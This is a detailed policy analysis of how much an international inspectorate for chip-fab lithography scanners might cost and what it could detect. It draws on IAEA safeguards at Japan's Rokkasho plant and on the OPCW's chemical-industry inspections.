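A resident team would probably cost less than repeated visits at a fab that needs more than about 50 to 125 days of inspectors' work a year. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem on a larger scale at Rokkasho in northern Japan, a plant with the capacity to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. The IAEA's preparations there show what it costs to add inspection equipment late, but because the plant has never run commercially, they don't show how well the equipment would detect cheating.

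### Early access to the design

The IAEA started work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction began. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls the plant the largest challenge the agency had faced. The report discusses mistakes openly, although Johnson once headed the IAEA's project there. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries met in a forum, largely at Japan's expense, to work out how to inspect such a large plant. By its final stage, the IAEA's project team had about 35 members, some of them lent by governments free of charge.

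Seeing the design early was of limited help to the IAEA. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), supplied preliminary plans in time for the IAEA to visit the site and plan its staffing. But the IAEA could not yet specify what it needed, and JNFL's contracts made the design hard to change. Japanese engineers built an exact copy of the tank used to measure dissolved fuel, but sheaths inside the real tank still trapped air and distorted the pressure readings. JNFL had to cut the sheaths out, at great cost.

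Rokkasho now has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras that track nuclear material from the arrival of spent fuel to the end of the process. Ehinger and Johnson attribute the heavy use of automatic systems partly to the plant's remote location, and think a site closer to Vienna could rely more on people. Even with this automation, inspectors still spend a lot of time reviewing the camera footage.

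The IAEA and the Japanese government also share a laboratory at the plant, which gives quick results and avoids shipping most samples to Austria. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that sharing creates an opportunity for tampering. They say the IAEA shares the laboratory with the operator, whereas Ehinger and Johnson say it shares it with the state. The objection holds in either case, because the IAEA is there to catch a government that cheats.

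### Trusting the operator's instruments

The forum recommended that inspectors share instruments with the government, and sometimes with JNFL, to save money and space. Inspectors then have to authenticate the data by checking that it comes from the right instrument and that nobody has altered it. They use sealed enclosures, encryption and comparisons between neighbouring tanks. The IAEA also built a system for the plant's automatic sampling equipment that tracks each vial from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back.

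Most of the shared instruments had few such protections when installed, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) conclude in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that separate instruments may be better where possible.

A compute agency would face the same choice with scanner logs. The machines already produce them, but proving that an operator hasn't edited them could cost more than installing independent sensors.

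### Inspection days and who paid

The IAEA publishes only a worldwide total for inspection days, so Rokkasho's figure has to come from estimates and Japanese records. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so 800 tonnes contain about 8,000 kg, or 8,000 effective kilograms. The formula for plutonium plants gives a legal ceiling of 30 × √8,000, or about 2,680 PDI a year. The plutonium in the plant's stored fuel could raise that ceiling.

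Practice at Tokai, Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant, suggests a lower figure. When Tokai was running, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three daily shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory check. ATOMICA (2006), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, says inspectors are normally present around the clock at working reprocessing plants and predicts that Integrated Safeguards will save little there.

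| Basis | Person-days a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rokkasho at full output | 2,680 PDI | Legal ceiling, from throughput |
| One inspector per shift, every day | 1,095 PDI | Estimate |
| One inspector per shift, 200–250 days | 600–750 PDI | Estimate |
| Three Japanese reprocessing facilities, 2025 | 717 | Record for Japan's own inspectors |

The last row comes from the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* and includes Tokai, which Japan is decommissioning. The figure is probably similar to the IAEA's own effort. According to the regulator's briefing for plant operators, *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026), Japan accounts for more than 20% of all IAEA inspection person-days. Based on the above estimate of the IAEA's total, that is at least 1,640 to 1,860 PDI, compared with the 1,954 person-days that Japan's inspectors recorded across the country.

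More than a third of those 1,954 days therefore went to reprocessing facilities, although reprocessing recovered no additional plutonium that year, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. An idle site that holds sensitive material still needs inspecting, and so would a fab that had stopped production but kept its scanners.

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost of Rokkasho's safeguards, but the total is unclear. Johnson and Ehinger say that the IAEA cannot afford the systems a large commercial plant needs. Running costs are a little clearer. The body that carries out most of Japan's inspections has an annual budget of $30 million and 160 staff, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources*. It covers the whole country, not just Rokkasho, and its staff include 40 chemical analysts and 30 inspectors. A scanner inspectorate would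 need few chemists, so its budget would be divided differently.

### Still unfinished in 2026

Construction at Rokkasho began in 1993 and tests with spent fuel began in 2006, according to Sekiguchi (2014). The plant was still incomplete in June 2026. *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況について* (2026), a progress report by Kansai Electric Power, which is helping JNFL finish the plant, kept the target of completion by March 2027. Japan's regulator has added seven inspector posts over two years to prepare for the extra work.

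Rokkasho therefore offers good evidence of how hard inspections are to prepare, but little evidence of whether they work. Japan was also a willing host. It helped to pay, and the team that designed the safeguards named full cooperation as the most important reason for their success, as Kuperman and colleagues note. Chinese or American fabs might cooperate much less with inspectors from a rival power, and the Rokkasho case doesn't show how much that would add to the cost.

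### Why more visits don't fix a measurement error

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity. If measurements at Rokkasho are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty on the 8,000 kg of plutonium handled in a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An inspector who finds 8 kg less than the records show can't tell whether it was stolen or the difference is measurement error.

A loss must be even larger to be detected reliably. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any discrepancy below about 1.64 times the uncertainty. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, a real loss must be twice as large, or 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is about 260 kg. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure, 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

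Balancing the material accounts more often helps detect a sudden theft. In one week the plant would process about 154 kg, so the detection threshold, 3.3 times 1% of that, would be only 5 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is still in the pipes. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors can't do one every week. A patient thief could also stay below the threshold by taking a few hundred grams at a time. Extra visits would mostly repeat measurements with the same instruments and the same biases.

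At Rokkasho, the IAEA monitors the process as well as measuring the material. Instruments track solutions as they move from tank to tank, and inspectors check whether the plant is running as JNFL declares. Inspectors also track neptunium, a by-product, because an undeclared change in the process could send it to the wrong place.

### Scanners are items, but wafers come in bulk

Inspectors can count scanners exactly, so none of this arithmetic applies to their number. A megafab, a very large chip plant that often spreads over several connected buildings, may hold dozens of them. At 20 minutes a machine, two inspectors working separately could check 60 in two days. They should treat the connected buildings as one site and match serial numbers across it, so that a scanner moved between buildings does not look stolen from one and undeclared in the other.

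A small percentage of a very large fab's output is also a large amount. If a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, 1% of a year's production is 12,000 wafers. At an assumed 60 large AI chips per wafer, that is 720,000 chips before defects. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, but they can't measure plutonium in solution exactly, so the uncertainty at a fab would come from the operator's account of what happened to each wafer. Fabs scrap some wafers, use others for tests and print some layers twice, and an operator could use any of these to hide a diverted wafer.

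Tokai had a similar problem with waste. In January 2003, Japan reported that 206 kg less plutonium had come out of the plant over its lifetime than the estimates for the incoming fuel implied. A few months later it cut the gap to 59 kg by assigning the rest to liquid waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know those amounts so precisely. A fab could avoid part of this problem by keeping scrapped wafers until inspectors had seen them.

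Inspectors could also compare the total number of exposures on all scanners with the number that the declared chips should need. This would resemble the neptunium check, and it would catch a large undeclared programme. It might miss a small one, because repeated layers and test wafers would make the total uncertain by some percentage, and even a small percentage of a megafab's output is a lot of chips.

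### When a resident team costs less

Visiting inspectors lose time to travel and to setting up, which includes security checks, cleanroom training and unpacking equipment. Residents avoid most of this, but the agency pays them all year. If a visit takes t days of travel, s days of set-up and w days of useful work per inspector, residents become cheaper once the fab needs more useful days a year than:

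R ÷ (c × (t + s + w)/w + e × s/w)

Here R is the annual cost of the resident team, c is the cost of a visiting inspector's field day, and e is the daily cost of an escort from the fab's staff. The table uses €300,000 a year for each of two residents, including housing and a secure office; €3,000 per field day, as above; and €600 a day for an escort. All of these except the field-day figure are guesses.

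| Type of visit | Travel days | Set-up days | Useful days | Residents cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48 useful days a year |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 2 | 77 |
| Medium, with equipment and clearances ready | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Long | 2 | 1 | 5 | 122 |
| Medium, from a base nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 125 |

Escorts hardly affect the result, because resident inspectors probably need them too. Doubling the cost of escorts lowers the figure in the second row only from 77 days to 74. Travel matters much more, and an office near a cluster of fabs could remove most of it. The IAEA has had a regional office in Tokyo since 1984, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

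Confirming that scanners are present would not justify a resident team. Monthly one-day visits by two inspectors come to 24 useful inspector-days a year, half the number at which a resident team costs the same as short visits. Checking how the scanners are used might justify one, because catching a month-long forbidden run would take 35 random visits a year. With two inspectors, that comes to 70 useful inspector-days, so a resident pair would be cheaper. Residents could also walk onto the fab floor without the operator first seeing them arrive from abroad.

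Keeping one inspector on every shift around the clock would take 1,095 inspector-days in the fab each year, or about seven resident inspectors if each works 160 days there. That would cost about €2.8 million a year with escorts, compared with €6 million for the same coverage through five-day visits.

Inspectors also become more useful as they get to know a site. Ehinger and Johnson consider knowledgeable on-site inspectors the most valuable resource at Rokkasho, ahead of its expensive data system. At a small German plant, inspectors learned which activities were routine and which needed a closer look. But resident inspectors may grow too close to the people they inspect, so a compute agency would need to rotate them and pay to train their replacements.

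### Building inspection into new fabs

Japan's nuclear plants show how difficult and expensive it can be to add inspection equipment later. At Tokai, early retrofits were unusable or inadequate, and the IAEA gave up on automatic sampling because installing it would have been too intrusive and expensive. Ehinger and Johnson say that running new data lines through a finished plant is nearly impossible. At a plutonium fuel plant on the Tokai site, the operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing the sealed boxes in which it handled plutonium, after material stuck inside them had distorted the accounts.

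Fabs are easier to alter than plants full of radioactive pipes, so these costs don't apply directly to them. But work in a cleanroom can stop production, so chipmakers have their own reason to want cables and sensor mounts installed before a fab opens.

Building equipment in early carries a different risk, that the plant will be delayed, as has happened at the fuel plant next to Rokkasho. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues) describes plans for more than 20 automatic measuring systems and more than 50 cameras there. The IAEA started work on the project in 2005, and a joint committee with JNFL and the government approves each shared system before the next stage of work. Since 2023, the IAEA's team has also used a 3D model to choose places for equipment in rooms that had not yet been built. Construction stopped in 2011 and resumed only in 2022, which put the project far behind schedule.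 Delays mean paying staff for longer and replacing equipment and software that age before the plant opens, although the IAEA can send unused cameras elsewhere.

The sensible compromise for fabs is to build in the parts that become outdated slowly and are hard to add later, such as cable routes, a lockable room for inspectors and mounting points with a clear view of the scanners. Cameras and software can be added once a treaty exists. The agency would need to publish its requirements before chipmakers finalise their designs, which the IAEA failed to do at Rokkasho.

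There is still time to plan for inspection before much of the fleet is installed. SEMI's list includes 150 facilities that may start volume production in 2026 or later, and the projection above has 525 of the 900 EUV scanners in use at the end of 2031 arriving after 2026. Because ASML makes all EUV scanners, one agreement with the company could put tamper-resistant logs in every new one. At Rokkasho, inspectors had to authenticate shared instruments system by system.

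## Inspection records of the chemical weapons treaty

The Rokkasho site needs inspectors all year round. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) covers more than 5,000 commercial chemical plants with about 100 inspectors, and most of them go decades between visits. At the OPCW's rates, inspecting the world's roughly 850 scanner sites would take about 620 inspector-days and €6 million a year. These figures are a lower bound, because such infrequent visits would almost never catch a scanner being misused.

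### Four classes of plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets the chemical industry keep operating. Governments declare the plants that could contribute to a weapons programme, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check a sample of them. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but nobody makes them in large commercial quantities. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but might be able to make weapons materials.

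The table gives the number of sites in each class at the end of 2024, from the OPCW's annual report (2025), and the limits set by the convention's verification annex.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Visits in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 hours | No fixed limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
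| Other plants | 4,441 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 |
| **All** | **5,072** | | | **200** |

The OPCW chooses Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. It selects Schedule 3 sites and other plants at random, weighting the draw to spread visits across regions and to reflect what it knows about each plant. A site that inspectors have already visited under another class is less likely to be selected. This reduces repeat visits, but it also lets the operator infer that an inspection is less likely than usual in the next few years.

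The treaty also protects countries with many plants by capping the number of visits they must accept. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants combined, the cap is 20 visits a year, or three plus 5% of the country's plants if that is fewer. India reached 20 in 2014 and 2017, according to its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A scanner treaty should not copy this rule, because China, with an estimated 30 to 40 immersion sites, would have to accept only four or five visits a year.

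### Visits, days and money

The OPCW made 241 industry visits every year from 2015 to 2019, but only 80 in 2021 because of the pandemic. By 2024 the number had risen to 200. The remaining shortfall of 41 was entirely in the two largest classes, with visits to Schedule 3 sites down from 19 to 10 and visits to other plants down from 169 to 137. Visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites had not fallen.

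The OPCW's latest budget, adopted in November 2025, provides for 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India (*Agenda Item 13*, 2025) and Britain (*Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026) both pressed for the return to 241. Even the 210 visits for 2026 are now in doubt, because the OPCW planned to pause operations that December for lack of money (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

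The OPCW's verification budget pays for work on old and abandoned weapons as well as industry visits, so estimating the cost of a visit requires separating out industry's share. The OPCW (2023) set aside €32.8 million for verification in 2024, and inspectors worked 3,530 inspector-days that year, an average of €9,300 per inspector-day. Industry visits took 2,223 of those days, or 63%, so their share is about €20.7 million.

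| Class | Share of sites visited in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit | Planned travel and other direct costs per visit | Share of verification budget per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 39% | 20.8 | €19,000 | €194,000 |
| Schedule 2 | 18% | 18.0 | €24,000 | €167,000 |
| Schedule 3 | 3% | 9.8 | €22,000 | €91,000 |
| Other plants | 3% | 8.3 | €13,000 | €77,000 |
| **All** | **4%** | **11.1** | **€16,000** | **€103,000** |

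The last column is approximate. The budget also covers a laboratory and a team that investigates chemical attacks, so industry's true share may be smaller, but the budget leaves out most headquarters administration. An extra visit costs far less than the average visit. The verification budget rises by about €960,000 in 2027, when the OPCW is due to make 31 more visits. That is about €31,000 for each extra visit, and less if rising prices account for part of the increase.

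The inspector-days also give a rough idea of team size. A Schedule 2 visit could involve four people for four or five days, and a visit to one of the other plants could involve three people for just under three days. Since inspections of those other plants can last at most 24 hours, the count probably includes briefings, report writing or travel. An OPCW inspector-day is therefore closer to the IAEA's field day than to its PDI.

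The OPCW saves on travel by sending some teams straight from one plant to another. It ran 54 of these combined missions in 2024, 42 of them within a single country. A compute agency could do the same in Taiwan or South Korea, where many fabs are close together.

The OPCW's inspectors spent surprisingly little time on inspections in 2024, an average of 34 days for each of the 103 posts on its inspection teams, including work on old weapons and special missions. Some posts may have been vacant, and inspectors also train for emergencies. The earlier estimate of €3,000 per field day was based on 80 days a year in the field. At 34 days, the same inspector would cost about €6,300 a day.

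### Why the IAEA spends more per site

The IAEA spends about 32 times as much on each place it covers, mainly because it visits far more often.

| Measure | OPCW industry visits | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | 5,072 | about 1,300 |
| Visits per place a year | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| Days per visit | 11.1 inspector-days | 4.7 field days |
| Verification budget per day | €9,300 | €12,200 |
| Verification budget per visit | €103,000 | €57,000 |
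| Verification budget per place | €4,100 | €132,000 |

The difference reflects what each agency is trying to find out. The IAEA's material accounts and timeliness goals require regular visits. OPCW inspectors check that a plant's declaration is correct and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, but the OPCW does not try to follow every tonne of a chemical through industry. DESNZ, the energy department that handles these visits in the UK, describes the process as a way of building confidence.

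OPCW visits are probably longer than IAEA visits because the team is often seeing the plant for the first time. IAEA inspectors return to sites they know, and some of their visits need only one person for a day. A compute agency that visited each fab every few years should therefore budget for the longer OPCW visit, even if its inspectors only had to count scanners.

### What so few visits can detect

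Most of the problems inspectors found in 2024 were in the paperwork. They asked for more information in declarations after 108 of the 200 visits, and 11 visits left issues that needed further attention. Three teams reached plants that were not open to inspection because of errors in the declarations. No visit ended with a recorded "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for an unresolved doubt about compliance. Only six visits involved sampling and analysis. These results would look much the same whether every plant complied or a few did not.

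In 2003, OPCW inspectors were visiting 1.5% of plants in the largest class each year, and OPCW staff told member states that they were concerned about this low rate, according to a leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague (2003). The rate has since doubled to 3.1%, but inspectors still visit each plant only once every 32 years on average. If a plant ran a forbidden process for ten years, inspectors would have only a 27% chance of visiting it in that time.

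The usual defence is that these plants make no listed chemicals and that even a small chance of a visit may deter a company. This is reasonable for a company acting alone, which would risk its business, but much less convincing for a government with its own weapons programme, which could leave the relevant plants out of its declaration.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. It joined the convention in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. A team looking for gaps in the declaration got Syria to amend it 20 times, adding a production plant and four research sites. But 19 of the team's 26 questions were still open at the end of 2024, just after the Assad government fell. The OPCW (2026) now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In August 2026 it verified the destruction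 of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Trade records might help find undeclared equipment, but they have had mixed results for chemicals. Governments declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals, and the OPCW compares the two governments' declarations for each transfer. Of 807 Schedule 2 and 3 transfers large enough to need declaring in 2023, 567 showed discrepancies. For Schedule 1 chemicals, both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers. A register of EUV scanners should resemble the Schedule 1 records, since there are few machines and one seller. A register of second-hand legacy tools could easily have as many discrepancies as the Schedule 2 and 3 records.

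### The same rates at chip fabs

The table below applies the rates for Schedule 1 plants to EUV sites, the rates for Schedule 2 plants to sites with immersion tools but no EUV, and the rates for the OPCW's largest class to the remaining sites. The pairing is based on how much each type of scanner matters for AI chips, not on any similarity between fabs and chemical plants.

| Type of fab | Sites | Visits a year | Inspector-days | Cost a year | Chance of a visit to a given site within three years |
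|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 20 | 8 | 164 | €1.5 million | 78% |
| Immersion, no EUV | 80 | 15 | 264 | €2.5 million | 46% |
| Legacy only | 750 | 23 | 193 | €1.8 million | 9% |
| **All** | **850** | **46** | **about 620** | **€5.8 million** | |

At the OPCW's 34 days per post, this would take about 18 inspectors. The cost estimate assumes that a small new agency could match the OPCW's cost per day, which is optimistic because it would spread the cost of its headquarters and data systems over fewer visits. At the IAEA's average spending per location, the same 850 sites would cost about 19 times as much.

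This programme would have a good chance of eventually noticing a missing EUV scanner, even if operators had advance notice of inspections. But if an immersion fab printed forbidden chips for 30 days, inspectors would have only about a 1.5% chance of visiting during that time. With two days' notice, the operator could also change the masks and move the wafers before the inspectors arrived. A treaty that limits what scanners print would therefore need far more than 620 inspector-days, or instruments that do not yet exist.

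The OPCW's main lesson for a compute agency is to visit riskier sites more often. In any year, the OPCW is 13 times as likely to visit a given Schedule 1 site as a given plant in its largest class. If a compute agency ignored class and visited 4% of all scanner sites each year, which is the OPCW's overall average, it would make 34 visits a year, and on average fewer than one would be to an EUV site.

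### Who inspects in other treaties

The OPCW and the IAEA both employ their own inspectors, but many arms control treaties let governments inspect one another. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4% of cases, and bilateral treaties in 4.9%. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the other party.

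The data set is small. The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, and if those are the counts, the tenfold difference depends on three bilateral cases. The difference in remote monitoring may also be due more to what the treaties cover than to who inspects. Cameras and seals work well on stored nuclear material, and seismic stations can detect a nuclear test, but the OPCW still depends on declarations and visits at commercial plants.

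The case for an international inspectorate is strong even without these percentages. Scanners are spread over too many countries for each government to inspect all the others, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Mutual inspection can also require many people. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside one Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The OPCW has only about three times as many inspectors for all the plants it inspects.

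Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate instead of giving the work to the IAEA. As an institution it would be modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it deals with industry. Its technical design would follow that of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests through a network of 337 facilities. The first layer would be continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the data looked wrong or a government asked, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that recruitment would be harder than at the IAEA or OPCW because AI companies pay so much more.

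This design suits data centres better than fabs. Export data could help track scanners, and electricity use might reveal an undeclared fab, which routine visits to declared sites cannot do. But a scanner draws about the same power whether it prints phone chips or forbidden AI chips, so the first layer would not detect misuse.

Any member of the chemical treaty can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. No government has requested one in almost 30 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments are unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Under their proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation.

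That would be valuable in a treaty that put both the United States and China under inspection. But automatic triggers need very reliable instruments. We estimated earlier that monitors on EUV and immersion scanners would cause 88 unnecessary visits a year, almost twice the 46 visits in the whole OPCW-style programme.

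## Production data: what an inspection costs the fab

Intensive inspection of an EUV fab, with 35 surprise visits a year, would probably cost its owner about $4 million a year, or 0.03% of revenue. If the fab couldn't make up any of the scanner time inspectors used, the cost would rise to about 0.13% of revenue. The inspected company bears these costs, so they don't appear in the budgets of agencies like the IAEA and the OPCW. The company would also risk losing trade secrets, a risk that is harder to price and may well matter more.

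### The value of an hour

The simplest measure is the price of the machine. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, at roughly $180 million. The site also reports that ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025 for €11.6 billion, or about $278 million each at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. That average includes four of the more expensive High-NA machines. The midpoint of the two prices is about $230 million, or $5,800 an hour when spread over five years with the machine available 90% of the time.

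Immersion tools are cheaper. They made up 42% of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026). Dividing that revenue by the 131 tools sold gives about $90 million each, or $2,300 an hour.

These figures understate the loss at a fab that can sell everything it makes, because the fab loses chips as well as the use of the machine. The value of the chips lost per hour is roughly the machine's exposures per hour, divided by the exposures each finished wafer needs, times the price of a finished wafer.

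| | EUV scanner, 3 nm chips | Immersion scanner, 7 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per hour | $5,800 | $2,300 |
| Rated exposures an hour | 220 | 295 |
| Assumed exposures an hour in production | 80 | 150 |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 20 | 34 |
| Finished wafers an hour | 4 | 4.4 |
| Price of a wafer | $25,000 | $10,000 (assumed) |
| **Revenue per hour** | **$100,000** | **$44,000** |

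The figure of 20 EUV exposures is for Samsung's 3 nm generation and comes from *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Reported prices for TSMC's 3 nm wafers range from about $20,000 to $27,000, according to TrendForce.

TSMC's accounts suggest that the EUV scanner earns far less than the $275,000 an hour it would earn at its rated speed. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its 2, 3 and 5 nm generations supplied 69% of wafer revenue. TSMC probably has around 200 EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Even if all of TSMC's revenue came from wafers, those three generations would have earned only about $81,000 per EUV machine for each available hour.

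One reason for the gap is that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* gives the machine's speed at a fixed dose of light, and layers that need a higher dose take longer. Scanners also sit idle when no wafers are ready, and fabs use them for test wafers and research. Assuming 80 exposures an hour allows for all this.

Both hourly figures are based on the full value of the wafer, which is right only if lithography limits the fab's output. If wafers are already waiting for another machine, stopping a scanner for an hour may cost nothing.

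### Lost output and delayed output

Stopping a scanner does not usually ruin the wafers waiting for it. Some that already have a light-sensitive coating may need to be stripped and recoated, but most just wait. Whether the fab loses the value of those wafers depends on how much spare capacity it has to catch up.

TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If a scanner is that busy, a one-hour stop delays 0.966 hours of work, and each later hour has only 0.034 hours to spare. The scanner would need about 28 hours to catch up, compared with four hours at 80% utilisation.

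Other scanners can shorten the delay. At a site with 19 EUV scanners, all equally busy and able to share the work, the backlog would clear about half an hour after the stopped machine restarted. But fabs often keep a wafer's most critical layers on the same scanner, because small differences between machines can misalign the pattern.

TSMC is probably short of capacity for its newest chips, even though the company-wide average doesn't show it. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC says it is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, while demand for many older types of chip is "not that strong". A prudent estimate would therefore treat an hour of production lost on an EUV tool at TSMC as unrecoverable, but an hour lost on an immersion tool that makes older chips as mostly recoverable.

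### Getting into the cleanroom

A common cleanroom standard, ISO class 5, allows 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air, while ordinary room air can contain tens of millions. People shed skin and fibres, so visitors wear a hood, mask, coverall, boots and gloves, and leave make-up and ordinary paper outside. Staff wipe down any equipment visitors bring and may check that its radio signals won't disturb the machines.

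The lithography area has yellow lighting because blue and ultraviolet light would expose the coating on the wafers, so inspectors could not use an ordinary torch or camera flash there. They would also need an escort throughout and training on toxic gases, acids, lasers and evacuation. To inspect an EUV machine, they would have to visit the floor below too, which usually houses the laser that powers the machine's light source.

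The times below are rough assumptions for one inspector on an eight-hour day.

| Activity | First visit | Return visit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and handing in phones | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Safety and cleanroom training | 2 hours | None |
| Checking and cleaning equipment | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Gowning and ungowning, twice | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Left for inspection** | **3 hours** | **6 hours** |

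At 20 minutes a machine, two inspectors could check 18 scanners on a first visit and 36 on a return visit. On a return visit, they could confirm in one day that all 17 to 19 important machines at an average site are present. Keeping the inspectors' training valid between visits would save more time than speeding up the checks.

### Which checks stop a scanner

Most of the checks that confirm a scanner's presence do not interrupt it. The times in this table are also assumptions.

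| Check | Scanner time used |
|---|---|
| Reading the serial plate | None |
| Watching through a window or from the aisle | None |
| Copying logs or the list of installed upgrades | None |
| Comparing stored masks with a declared list | None, unless the fab needs one of them |
| Printing a test wafer | About an hour |
| Opening outer panels | Up to a few hours |
| Opening the vacuum chamber of an EUV scanner | A day or more |

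The last check takes so long because air absorbs EUV light. After opening the chamber, engineers have to pump it out again and test the machine before it can return to production. If the fab lost all of the machine's output, one day of downtime would cost about $2.4 million.

Most of this time could overlap with planned maintenance. ASML aims for its High-NA machines to be available 90% of the time, and eventually 93%, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. At those rates, a scanner would be out of use for about 610 to 880 hours a year, and eight hours of inspection would take up about 1% of that. Engineers also print test wafers before they return a machine to production, and inspectors could watch them do it.

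The drawback of inspecting during maintenance is that the operator knows when it is coming and could prepare the machine. A fab could report each maintenance period before it began, and inspectors could choose at random which ones to attend. Random attendance would also make it riskier to use a reported shutdown to hide changes, the weakness that Goldston and colleagues found in their own design. But inspectors could not learn from an open scanner or a test wafer what the machine had printed the week before.

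### What a visitor could learn

Even a count of scanners is commercially sensitive. TSMC's EUV fleet is known only approximately, and an exact figure for each fab would help a competitor estimate its capacity. Suppose a visitor learned that a fab had 20 EUV scanners, each making 80 exposures an hour for 90% of a 30-day month, and that each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures. The calculation is short:

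- 20 scanners × 80 exposures × 648 hours = about 1.04 million exposures a month
- 1.04 million ÷ 20 exposures per wafer = about 52,000 wafers a month

A visitor who also knew the customers' names could estimate how many chips each customer was about to receive. That would interest rival chip designers and stock traders as much as it would interest other fabs. When the US government asked chipmakers for supply-chain data in 2021, TSMC responded but withheld information on individual customers.

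Recipes are probably the most valuable secret. They set the dose, focus and other conditions for each layer, and a chipmaker can need months of trials to get them right. A rival might also learn from how a fab uses its machines. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV tool processed per day, partly through its own improvements to the equipment.

| What the visitor sees | What it could reveal | Possible protection | Cost to inspectors |
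|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the tools | Capacity and bottlenecks | Fixed route, with covers on other equipment | They may miss a scanner off the route |
| Recipes on screens | How to make each layer | Screens switched off | Little, if they are checking presence |
| Number of layers | Design of the process | Software that reports only whether the number is as declared | They must trust the software |
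| Throughput | Costs and capacity | Monthly totals, released late | They detect misuse later |
| Customer names | Product plans and sales | A code for each customer | They may not know who a chip is for |

These protections hinder inspectors little if a treaty limits only the number and location of scanners, but they become a serious obstacle if it limits what scanners print, because inspectors then need layer counts and masks as evidence.

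### Protections in other treaties

Other inspectorates already work under such restrictions. Under the chemical weapons treaty's rules for challenge inspections, a government can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to enter. This is called managed access, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol contains a similar right. OPCW inspectors can also set their chemical analysis software to a "blinded" mode, which shows them only the relevant chemicals in a sample. The closest equivalent at a fab would be software that read a scanner's log and reported only whether it matched the declaration, though someone would still have to prove that the log was genuine.

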